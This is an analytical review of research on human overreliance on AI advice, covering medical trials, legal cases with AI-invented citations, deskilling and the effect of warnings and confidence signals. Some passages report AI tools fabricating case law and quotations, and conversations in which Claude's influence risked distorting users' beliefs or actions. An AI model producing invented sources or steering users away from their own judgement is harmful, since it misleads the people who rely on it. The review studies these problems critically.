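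Even for someone who weighs costs and benefits carefully, a false belief matters only if it changes the decision. Suppose a user thinks an AI is wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 15%, an error costs 1,000 pounds and a check catches 80% of errors. By the rule given earlier, the user will make only checks that cost less than 40 pounds, although checks costing up to 120 pounds would be worthwhile. Correcting the belief would lead the user to make an 80-pound check they would otherwise have skipped. It wouldn't affect a 20-pound check, which they would make anyway, or a 200-pound check, which isn't worth making at either error rate.

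## Whether laboratory findings hold in real work

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the cases, the errors and the rewards. At work, AI errors are usually rarer, mistakes have more serious consequences, and a colleague may look at the result before anyone acts on it. But most workers are not being observed, and they may use the same system for years.

### How experiments differ from work

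An AI that is often wrong may make participants in an experiment suspicious, but it also gives them more wrong answers to accept. Suppose the AI in an experiment is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and participants accept half of its errors, so they make 15 mistakes. At work, the same people use a product that is wrong in 3 of 100 cases and accept 80% of its errors, so they make an average of 2.4 mistakes per 100 cases. They are more likely to accept any given error at work, but they make about a sixth as many mistakes.

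Small stakes probably inflate overreliance in experiments, because participants who lose nothing by being wrong have little reason to check the AI's advice. Many experiments also prevent people from looking things up, asking someone or postponing the decision. A second reader could catch some errors, but a colleague who sees the same AI output may make the same mistake, and in Skitka's flight simulator study a second crew member had no reliable effect.

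Other features of laboratory studies may hide overreliance. People who know that researchers are recording their answers may be more careful than usual. Sessions are also short, whereas complacency can develop over time. They are fairly quiet too, and people with many cases to finish and frequent interruptions have less attention to spare.

Real systems can also be less accurate than their users think. Sánchez cites a sepsis detection model, already used in hospitals, that had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because some of these differences would make the workplace figure higher than the laboratory one and others would make it lower, we can't simply scale one to get the other.

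### A live assistant in simulated consultations

Medical studies range from artificial tasks to ordinary care. The mammogram experiment used a simulated AI with planted errors. The physicians in Goh's study used a real chatbot, but on written cases that already contained the clinical findings. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to practice. Its physicians spoke with a simulated patient while a diagnostic assistant listened.

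Thirteen family physicians in Spain each held 20 voice consultations with patients simulated by an AI model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran without displaying anything. Physicians then submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family physicians graded without knowing whether the assistant had been visible.

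The physician's list included the right diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

In some consultations, the assistant ran in the background with its suggestions hidden, which showed how often physicians would have made its mistakes anyway. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the suggestion was wrong and hidden, they matched in 19 of 47 (40%). A study without the hidden condition might have reported 57% overreliance, although most of those errors would probably have happened without the AI. The adjusted difference between the visible and hidden conditions was 17 percentage points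 (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8, P = 0.09), so seeing wrong suggestions may have had no effect or a very large one.

Physicians also seemed no better at resisting wrong suggestions than right ones. In the remaining consultations, where the leading suggestion was right, their first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when it was visible and 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and 17 when it was wrong. Physicians still gained overall because the assistant was right more often than not. But the study had so few consultations that it could easily have missed some ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

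The assistant's errors were real rather than planted, but it was wrong in 38% of consultations because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. The physicians worked at home without interruptions, and they could not consult guidelines or colleagues, which probably made the assistant look more useful than it would be in a clinic. It appeared to help most on the hardest cases and to do slight harm on the easiest. However, the researchers ranked difficulty by how well physicians had done without AI. A case that had gone badly by chance therefore counted as hard, and its results would have looked better with the assistant even if the assistant had no effect. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

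### Trials in ordinary care

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because the AI missed them, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of such diagnoses was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse.

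The trial's results combine the effects of the AI's right and wrong advice, so radiologists may still have made some errors by following it. But any such errors did not outweigh the benefits. The mammogram experiment, with its 30% error rate, could not have shown this.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that physicians were adopting an AI's conclusions. Their randomised trial covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the consultation, two-thirds of the patients spent about three and a half minutes describing their problem to a chatbot called PreA, which then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading the report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA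 on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who hadn't used it.

The researchers trained a program on 876 of the physicians' notes to distinguish those for PreA patients from the rest. If physicians had been adopting the AI's text or assessments wholesale, the notes should have differed. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its "PreA" labels that were right, was 0.57 (P = 0.81). Tossing a coin for each note would score about the same, since about two-thirds of the notes were for PreA patients.

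Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". It is good evidence that physicians did not copy whole reports, since graders rated PreA's reports as much more complete than the physicians' notes, and pasted text would have stood out. But the researchers had made copying difficult by showing the reports only on patients' phones. A physician could still have accepted the AI's diagnosis and written it down in the usual way.

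The notes written with and without PreA reports could easily look alike even if physicians were accepting PreA's diagnoses. The physicians' recorded diagnosis agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases and contradicted it in at most 5.7%, and the rest of the notes had no diagnosis to compare. Many of the agreed diagnoses would probably have been the same without PreA. The same specialists also saw patients with and without reports, so any habits they picked up from PreA could have affected both sets of notes. The researchers also found no difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments, but replacing a right diagnosis with a wrong one would not change the number of diagnoses.

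The physicians' answers suggest that PreA had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said it was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 valued its preliminary diagnostic suggestions.

The trial also did not separate right advice from wrong, so finding no difference in the notes does not rule out overreliance, and a difference would not have proved it. If PreA were wrong in 4% of cases and physicians always followed it, only one note in 25 would contain one of its errors, and the program would probably not detect it. A stronger trial would have every patient talk to PreA but withhold some of the reports from physicians, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant's suggestions. Researchers could then see whether physicians made PreA's mistakes more often after reading its report.

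### Invented citations in court

Mistakes made with AI usually stay private, but in court the opposing side has a reason to look for errors in a filing. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which AI use was only alleged. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 in late November, up from 1,455 in May.

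The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, citing their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". The lawyers had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, which also made its answers harder for them to check.

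*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief that a Louisiana lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, believing that the AI had fixed the errors. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

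These 2,334 cases show that the failure occurs in real work with serious stakes, but not how common it is. If people had filed 100,000 documents written with AI, the cases would be 2.3% of them, and if they had filed 10 million, 0.02%. Nobody knows how many such documents were filed, though the number must be large. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, mostly law students working at firms, said they used AI at work.

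Even that number would give the wrong rate for overreliance, because to calculate how often people accept invented citations, we would need to know how often AI produced them, including those that users noticed and deleted. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research in which specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. If errors are anywhere near that common in practice, the vast majority never reach Charlotin's database. We cannot tell from the count whether users are catching them or courts are missing them.

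Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64% of his 100 confirmed or suspected entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because that depends on how much each group uses AI.

Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. The number fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better AI models and tools. If AI use in legal work was still growing, the rate per document fell faster than the count. But some of the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Legal Cheek's *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026) describes submissions that cited both invented cases and real ones that contradicted the lawyer's argument. Finding such a contradiction requires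 reading the case, whereas a quick search can expose an invented one.

### A judge's order

Public officials have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi judge's temporary order in a dispute over limits on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited a non-existent appeal decision, misidentified the parties, included invented passages of legislation and attributed statements to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have entered the record, but called the errors clerical. In October 2026, a US federal appeals court reviewed the judge's handling of the case, overturned a later injunction and ordered the case transferred to another judge.

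At least two people should review a court order like this before it takes effect, a safeguard that most experiments remove. The safeguard failed here, perhaps because each person assumed that someone else had checked the draft. The errors came to light after the court issued the order, when people outside the court had good reason to read it closely. An internal government memo with similar errors might never have such readers.

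### Conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and the University of Toronto, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, so the researchers could calculate how often a problem occurred. An AI tool rated and summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read users' messages. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which people end up with inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values.

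The researchers could seldom see what users went on to believe or do, so they mostly measured the potential for three kinds of harm, which they call reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. In one pattern of action distortion, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three kinds of potential harm, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The newspaper Prothom Alo reports rates of about one in 1,300 for reality distortion and one in 6,000 for action distortion. The potential for harm was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

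These rates don't contradict the experiment in which people followed 80% of the wrong answers they saw, because the 80% covers only consultations in which the assistant was wrong, whereas the Claude rates cover all conversations, including those with accurate answers. The definition of disempowerment also excludes much ordinary deference, such as sensibly following Claude's advice without checking it.

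Rates this low are also sensitive to mistakes by the AI that rates the conversations. A rate of one in 1,300 means that the AI flagged about 1,150 of the 1.5 million conversations. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,600, about half of those flags would be false alarms. The analysis would also miss harm that builds up over many conversations, because the researchers analysed each one separately.

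User satisfaction is not a reliable way to detect potential harm. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. Some users who sent messages written by Claude later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Potential for harm also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers note that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

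### Losing the skill to check

Long use of AI may also make people worse at the task itself, which a single laboratory session can't show. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It measured how often 19 doctors who perform colonoscopies found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when working without AI. They found at least one in 28.4% of 795 procedures before their clinics began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures afterwards.

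A fall of six points is larger than chance would usually produce, but the study compared different patients at different times and had no group of doctors who never used AI. A change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. A doctor used to having a computer mark suspicious growths may search less carefully when it is off, but recover quickly after a reminder.

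Later authors disagree about how seriously to take the result. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution, while the review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* concludes that loss of skill may occur. The most useful response is a new trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

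| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before using it. For all 13 doctors together, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.95 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11). The fall in the earlier study was equivalent to a ratio of about 0.73, which is below this interval, so a loss that large seems unlikely here, at least for polyps of this size.

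The Norwegian doctors may still have become worse at finding smaller growths. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less, so doctors might come to depend on it most for these. The experienced doctors in Norway had gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they had little reason to depend on it. The inexperienced ones were still learning, and their general improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

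AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors and used existing records.

Any loss of skill would matter even if the AI were always available, because people need the same skill to notice its mistakes. When the AI fails to mark a polyp, the patient depends on the doctor's own search. In the checking rule given earlier, a loss of skill lowers d, the chance that a check finds and fixes an error. Suppose an AI is wrong 2% of the time, an error costs 1,000 pounds, and d falls from 80% to 60%. The share of errors that remain after a check doubles, from 20% to 40%, and the most a check is worth falls from 16 pounds to 12. A sensible user would then stop making a check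 that costs 14 pounds and would get less practice, which might lower d further.

Users may not notice a decline in their own performance, because they do not see the errors they have stopped catching. Colonoscopy clinics can measure it by comparing what doctors find in procedures done without AI before and after the clinic adopts it. Few offices can make a similar comparison, because few keep records of how well their staff did a task before using AI.

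## Whether knowing the risk changes behaviour

Users seldom discover how many of an AI's errors they miss, so it seems natural to warn them of the risk. Attempts include the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and a 20-hour course for doctors. These teach very different things, and neither can help unless what people learn affects their decisions.

### Four kinds of risk awareness

An accountant who asks a chatbot about tax rules can be aware of the risk in four ways:

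- She knows that AI errs if she knows that some of the chatbot's answers are wrong.
- She knows where it errs if she knows, for example, that it often quotes last year's thresholds but rarely gets a definition wrong.
- She knows what an error would cost if she knows that a wrong threshold could earn her client a fine.
- She knows her own tendency to miss errors if she knows that she skims well-written answers and has let mistakes through before.

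By the rule given earlier, a check is worth making if it costs less than p × d × L. If the accountant knows where AI errs, she can estimate p, the chance of an error, for each kind of question, which helps her tell right answers from wrong ones. If she knows what an error would cost, she has L and can save her effort for the answers that matter most. Knowing her own tendency to miss errors helps her estimate d, the chance that a check will catch one. If rereading an answer rarely exposes its mistakes, rereading is worth less than she thought, and she would do better to consult official guidance.

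A general warning conveys only that AI makes mistakes, which most people probably know already. Before starting, participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues expected ChatGPT to get three or four of the 20 questions wrong. This knowledge is also not always enough to prevent overreliance. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong instructions.

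### The case for telling users

The argument that awareness will reduce overreliance has five premises:

1. Users accept errors that they could catch.
2. They do so because they underestimate the risk.
3. Information corrects their estimate.
4. They have the corrected estimate in mind when they decide.
5. The caution this produces falls mainly on wrong advice.

Telling users about the risk prevents an error only if they could have caught it, they would have missed it because they underestimated the risk, the information corrects their estimate, and they remember the correction. Suppose each condition holds in half of the cases that meet the conditions before it. Awareness would then prevent about 6 of every 100 errors that users accept. That might still be worthwhile, because a line of text is easy to display. But if users also become warier of correct advice, the warning may cause more wrong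 answers than it prevents.

### Errors that users could catch

Users can easily correct some errors, such as a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, which takes one addition to check, but they cannot correct others on their own. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rejected the model's answer, their own was usually wrong. A warning helps people in this position only if they can look the matter up, ask someone or leave the question open.

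Users who could catch an error may skip the check to save effort rather than because they think the AI is safe. This explanation would fit the behaviour of Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid's reliability, and of Shaw and Nave's participants, who were more careful when they got pay and feedback. Information about the risk wouldn't change the behaviour of a user who already knows the error rate and has decided that checking isn't worth the time.

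But people who save effort can also underestimate the risk. In the checking rule, doubling p raises the value of a check as much as doubling L does. So someone who would check for a larger reward should also check if she learns that errors are twice as common as she thought. The wish to save effort undermines the case for making users aware of the risk only when they already estimate p about correctly, when checking isn't worth the effort even at the true p, or when someone else bears the loss.

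### What people believe after a warning

Information about AI's limits can lower trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 participants played the part of a language model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. But average trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 among those who did the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. The researchers suggest this happened because both groups' materials discussed AI's limitations. If so, people can become warier of AI without learning much about how it works.

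Making people more sceptical of AI may not protect them from a particular false claim it makes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a study by Spearing and colleagues in which interventions focused on the source of information made people more sceptical of AI, but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that AI had written.

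Some people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. One participant said the disclaimer increased their confidence in the information because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. A few such remarks do not show that disclaimers raise trust on average. One of the survey's measures also looks unreliable, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 for texts that had no disclaimer, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for texts that had one.

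People may be especially slow to accept information about their own weaknesses. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people see biases more readily in others than in themselves. The researchers described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, who rated on a nine-point scale how strongly they and the average American showed each one. The students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. In the following year's class, 30 students rated themselves at 5.05 and their average classmate at 5.85. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average read a description of how this bias could have affected their ratings, but still insisted that the ratings were accurate and objective.

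A user might therefore agree that people rely too much on chatbots and conclude that other people should be more careful. However, none of these surveys concerned AI, and the students did not think they were free of bias, since the midpoint of the scale meant showing a bias "somewhat". They also did not rate themselves as better than their classmates on three failings that people eventually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. Overreliance is often harder to notice, because a wrong answer that the user has accepted looks like any other answer until something goes wrong.

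Users have some insight into their own overreliance on AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.355 between undergraduates' overreliance and their own view of it, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. The researchers suggest showing students how often they accept the AI's suggestions. Students would find their own record harder to dismiss than a general statement about bias, which they can assume applies to other people.

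### Warnings that people stop noticing

A correct belief helps only if it comes to mind at the right time. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day will see the same warning more than 7,000 times a year. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compares this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. It suggests that disclaimers may work best for new users and in short interactions.

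Making a warning more prominent may not solve this, as Skitka found with the word "Verify" beside every message. Todkar also found no clear difference between small print, bold type and a banner. Banners above texts about AI were rated 3.11, only 0.01 lower than no disclaimer, which is hardly evidence for Todkar's interpretation that people had learned to ignore banners.

People can also know about a risk and wrongly believe they have dealt with it, like the Louisiana lawyer who relied on Claude to correct quotations that Claude had invented.

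Medical warnings within chatbots' answers have become rare. eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* describes a study, not yet peer reviewed, that found them in about 1% of AI outputs from 2025. The study did not count simple advice to see a doctor as a warning. Fewer warnings could reduce fatigue, but only if developers kept them for the answers most likely to be wrong or harmful.

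The clearest test of the standard warning found no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Students who saw a prominent warning with this advice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw none.

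The title claims more than the trial can show. Students without the warning already rejected the advice about 85% of the time, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have roughly halved or doubled how often students changed their diagnosis. And because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, the trial cannot show whether the warning affected students' responses to right and wrong advice differently. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those with the warning tended to explain why they disagreed, compared with 51% of those without it (p = 0.059). The warning may have made some students think harder about the advice without changing what they decided.

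### More caution or better judgement

A warning can make users harder to persuade, or it can make them better at spotting errors. Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that each piece of advice strikes the user as more or less plausible, and that the user accepts it if its plausibility is above a certain threshold. Right advice seems more plausible on average than wrong advice, but the two overlap, so any threshold lets some errors through and blocks some correct answers. The user's discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

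discrimination = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Suppose users accept 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. The z values are 1.64 and 0.84, so their discrimination is the difference, 0.80. A warning then lowers the two rates to 87.4% and 63.4%. Discrimination is still 0.80, and the users have only raised their threshold for accepting advice, by half a standard deviation. The change looks like better judgement because acceptance of wrong advice fell by more than twice as many points as acceptance of right advice.

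The table shows what this would mean in 100 cases. The last row is for users who accept as much correct advice as before but have become better at spotting errors, with a discrimination of 1.5.

| Users | AI right in 90: errors accepted | AI right in 90: correct answers rejected | AI right in 50: errors accepted | AI right in 50: correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 8.0 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
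| More cautious | 6.3 | 11.3 | 31.7 | 6.3 |
| Better at spotting errors | 5.6 | 4.5 | 27.9 | 2.5 |

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the extra caution prevents 1.7 accepted errors but makes users reject 6.8 more correct answers. With an AI that is right half the time, the figures are 8.3 and 3.8. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, this warning helps overall only when the AI is right less than about 69% of the time. At 90% accuracy, accepting an error would have to be about four times as serious as rejecting a correct answer to justify the warning. Many experiments use an AI that is right only about half the time, so a warning that improves results in the laboratory could make them worse with a more accurate product.

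Rejecting a correct answer to a yes-or-no question leads to a mistake, but a nurse who doubts a correct dose may look it up, find that it was right and lose only a few minutes. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong, from verification and from reliance. Of the 18 studies they tabulate, only two examine scepticism and six examine verification, so most of this research cannot show whether an intervention made people check more or just refuse more advice.

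### A disclaimer tested on right and wrong advice

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* reports how a disclaimer affected people's use of good and bad advice from GPT-4o. Four hundred people recruited online each answered two LSAT questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars, before and after seeing the advice. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad. For one of four groups, the advice ended with a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the problem.

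The table shows how often participants followed advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, participants count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| Task | Advice | Followed: no disclaimer | Followed: disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | Right | 66% | 71% |
| LSAT | Wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Jars | Better than own estimate | 80% | 74% |
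| Jars | No better than own estimate | 61% | 53% |

On the LSAT questions, these figures imply that discrimination rose from 0.26 to 0.70. The ratio between the rates of following right and wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). On the jars, discrimination stayed just under 0.6, and participants seem only to have become a little warier of all advice. The results may differ because people can check an answer to an LSAT question by rereading the passage, but can't count chickpeas hidden in the middle of a jar.

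The LSAT result is encouraging but uncertain. Each group gave only about 200 answers, and the researchers tested three interventions on two tasks, so a single p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer didn't measurably improve the accuracy of final answers. Participants who saw it also spent little more time on the advice than those who didn't, which is surprising if the disclaimer worked by making them check the advice.

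Vicente and Matute's later experiments with cell images offer some evidence that knowing the risk changes behaviour, since warning people about AI error reduced how far they adopted its mistakes. But that task was easy to check, and a general warning may help most when checking takes only a second look. The same warning might achieve much less under a long legal or medical answer that could take an hour to check.

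### Training in AI literacy

A course can teach users more than a one-line warning can. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians trained in using AI would still follow its wrong advice. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases.

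Every physician could use the usual diagnostic resources and choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The recommendations were error-free for 22 physicians, but the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations for the other 22. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

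| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, an average loss of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points on each affected case. Training therefore did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice, even though they were free to ignore it. As in the mammogram experiment, part of the gap may come from losing good advice, since there was no comparison group working without AI.

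The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost twice as many points, which would mean the course halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 14. They might even have lost fewer, since teaching people what LLMs can do and how to prompt them may also make them readier to use the answers. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training and give half of each group the flawed advice. A successful course would reduce the loss from flawed advice without lowering scores when the advice was right. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 participants, also included only trained physicians, as did a second trial by Qazi's group, which tested a prompt at the moment of decision.

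A teaching exercise for medical students has a similar limitation. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Most of the improvement was among students who had done poorly at first. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They noticed that it had changed their minds, but apparently could not tell whether it had helped. Every student was given the lecture, so it is unclear whether it reduced the number who got worse.

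*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared middle-school pupils who took a two-hour workshop with an untrained control group. The workshop changed how pupils used an LLM in a science task, at least in the short term, while the control group had trouble choosing effective prompts and challenging poor answers. The researchers don't expect two hours to produce lasting expertise. They also argue that evaluations of AI literacy should measure behaviour as well as self-reports, since people who score higher on a literacy questionnaire may not catch more errors. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) likewise focused on behaviour, studying how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on it.

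### Teaching people where the AI fails

Specific information about an AI system's failures looks more promising than general warnings. Blanchard and colleagues report that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the approaches they reviewed. Cabrera and colleagues found that describing to people where an AI system tended to fail improved their error checking and their reliance on the system in three kinds of task.

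The accountant's case shows why knowing where the AI errs could help much more than knowing only that it errs. Suppose the chatbot gets 10 of her 100 questions wrong, and 8 of those errors are among the 20 questions about thresholds. If she has time for 20 checks and knows only that AI errs, she will pick answers more or less at random and cover 2 of the errors on average. If she knows that most errors are in the threshold questions, she can check those instead and cover 8 with the same amount of work. She also has no reason to become warier of the other 80 answers, of which 78 are right.

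Knowing the subject may help in a similar way. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, undergraduates who knew more about programming used the AI's advice on it more effectively (r = 0.370). The advanced radiology residents also knew what to look for. In both studies, though, the people who knew more may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Someone has to find out where an AI fails before users can be taught about it, and users then have to recognise which questions are risky. The accountant may also become careless about the other 80 answers, two of which are wrong. If the developer updates the chatbot so that it gets the thresholds right but confuses two kinds of allowance, the accountant will go on checking the thresholds.

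## Prompts, explanations and confidence signals at the moment of decision

An accountant who has learned that her chatbot often gets thresholds wrong still has to recognise a threshold question. Help shown beside each answer can do this for her. Unlike a general warning, a red mark beside one answer raises the estimated chance of error for that answer alone, so she knows which answer is most worth checking.

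Help at the moment of decision takes three main forms. A confidence signal shows how likely the AI's answer is to be right, an explanation gives reasons for it, and cognitive forcing makes users think before they can see or accept the answer.

### Traffic lights for physicians

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence signal in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, for each case, a percentage confidence rating with a coloured light.

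Three language models from different developers produced the ratings, and the physicians saw the average. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets, orange if it was above that figure but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Graders scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain of that size would be substantial, since errors in half of the recommendations had lowered scores by 14 points in the first trial by Qazi's group. However, the two trials used different models, and the true gain could be quite small.

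The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights, because every physician in the treatment group saw both. The figure may have made physicians warier of all the recommendations, the lights may have directed them to the flawed ones, or the two may have worked only in combination. The figure also set the boundary between red and orange lights. Researchers would need one group with only the figure and another with only the lights to separate the effects. There is some reason to think the lights contributed, since ChatGPT's accuracy on the datasets was presumably well above 50%, the share of recommendations that were right in the trial. The figure alone would then have given physicians little reason to suspect that half the recommendations were wrong.

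An average score also doesn't show how the physicians used right and wrong advice. If the 7.6 points cover all six cases, they could come from a 15-point gain on the flawed cases and no change on the others, or from a 20-point gain on the flawed cases and a 5-point loss on the others. In a clinic where one recommendation in 20 is wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 0.8 points, while the second would lower it by almost 4.

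The lights may also have worked better than they would in practice, because the researchers planted the errors. A model can probably detect an error inserted into its answer more easily than one it would make itself. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models that rated the recommendations, and the other two may share some of its natural mistakes, in which case all three would give the same wrong answer a high confidence rating.

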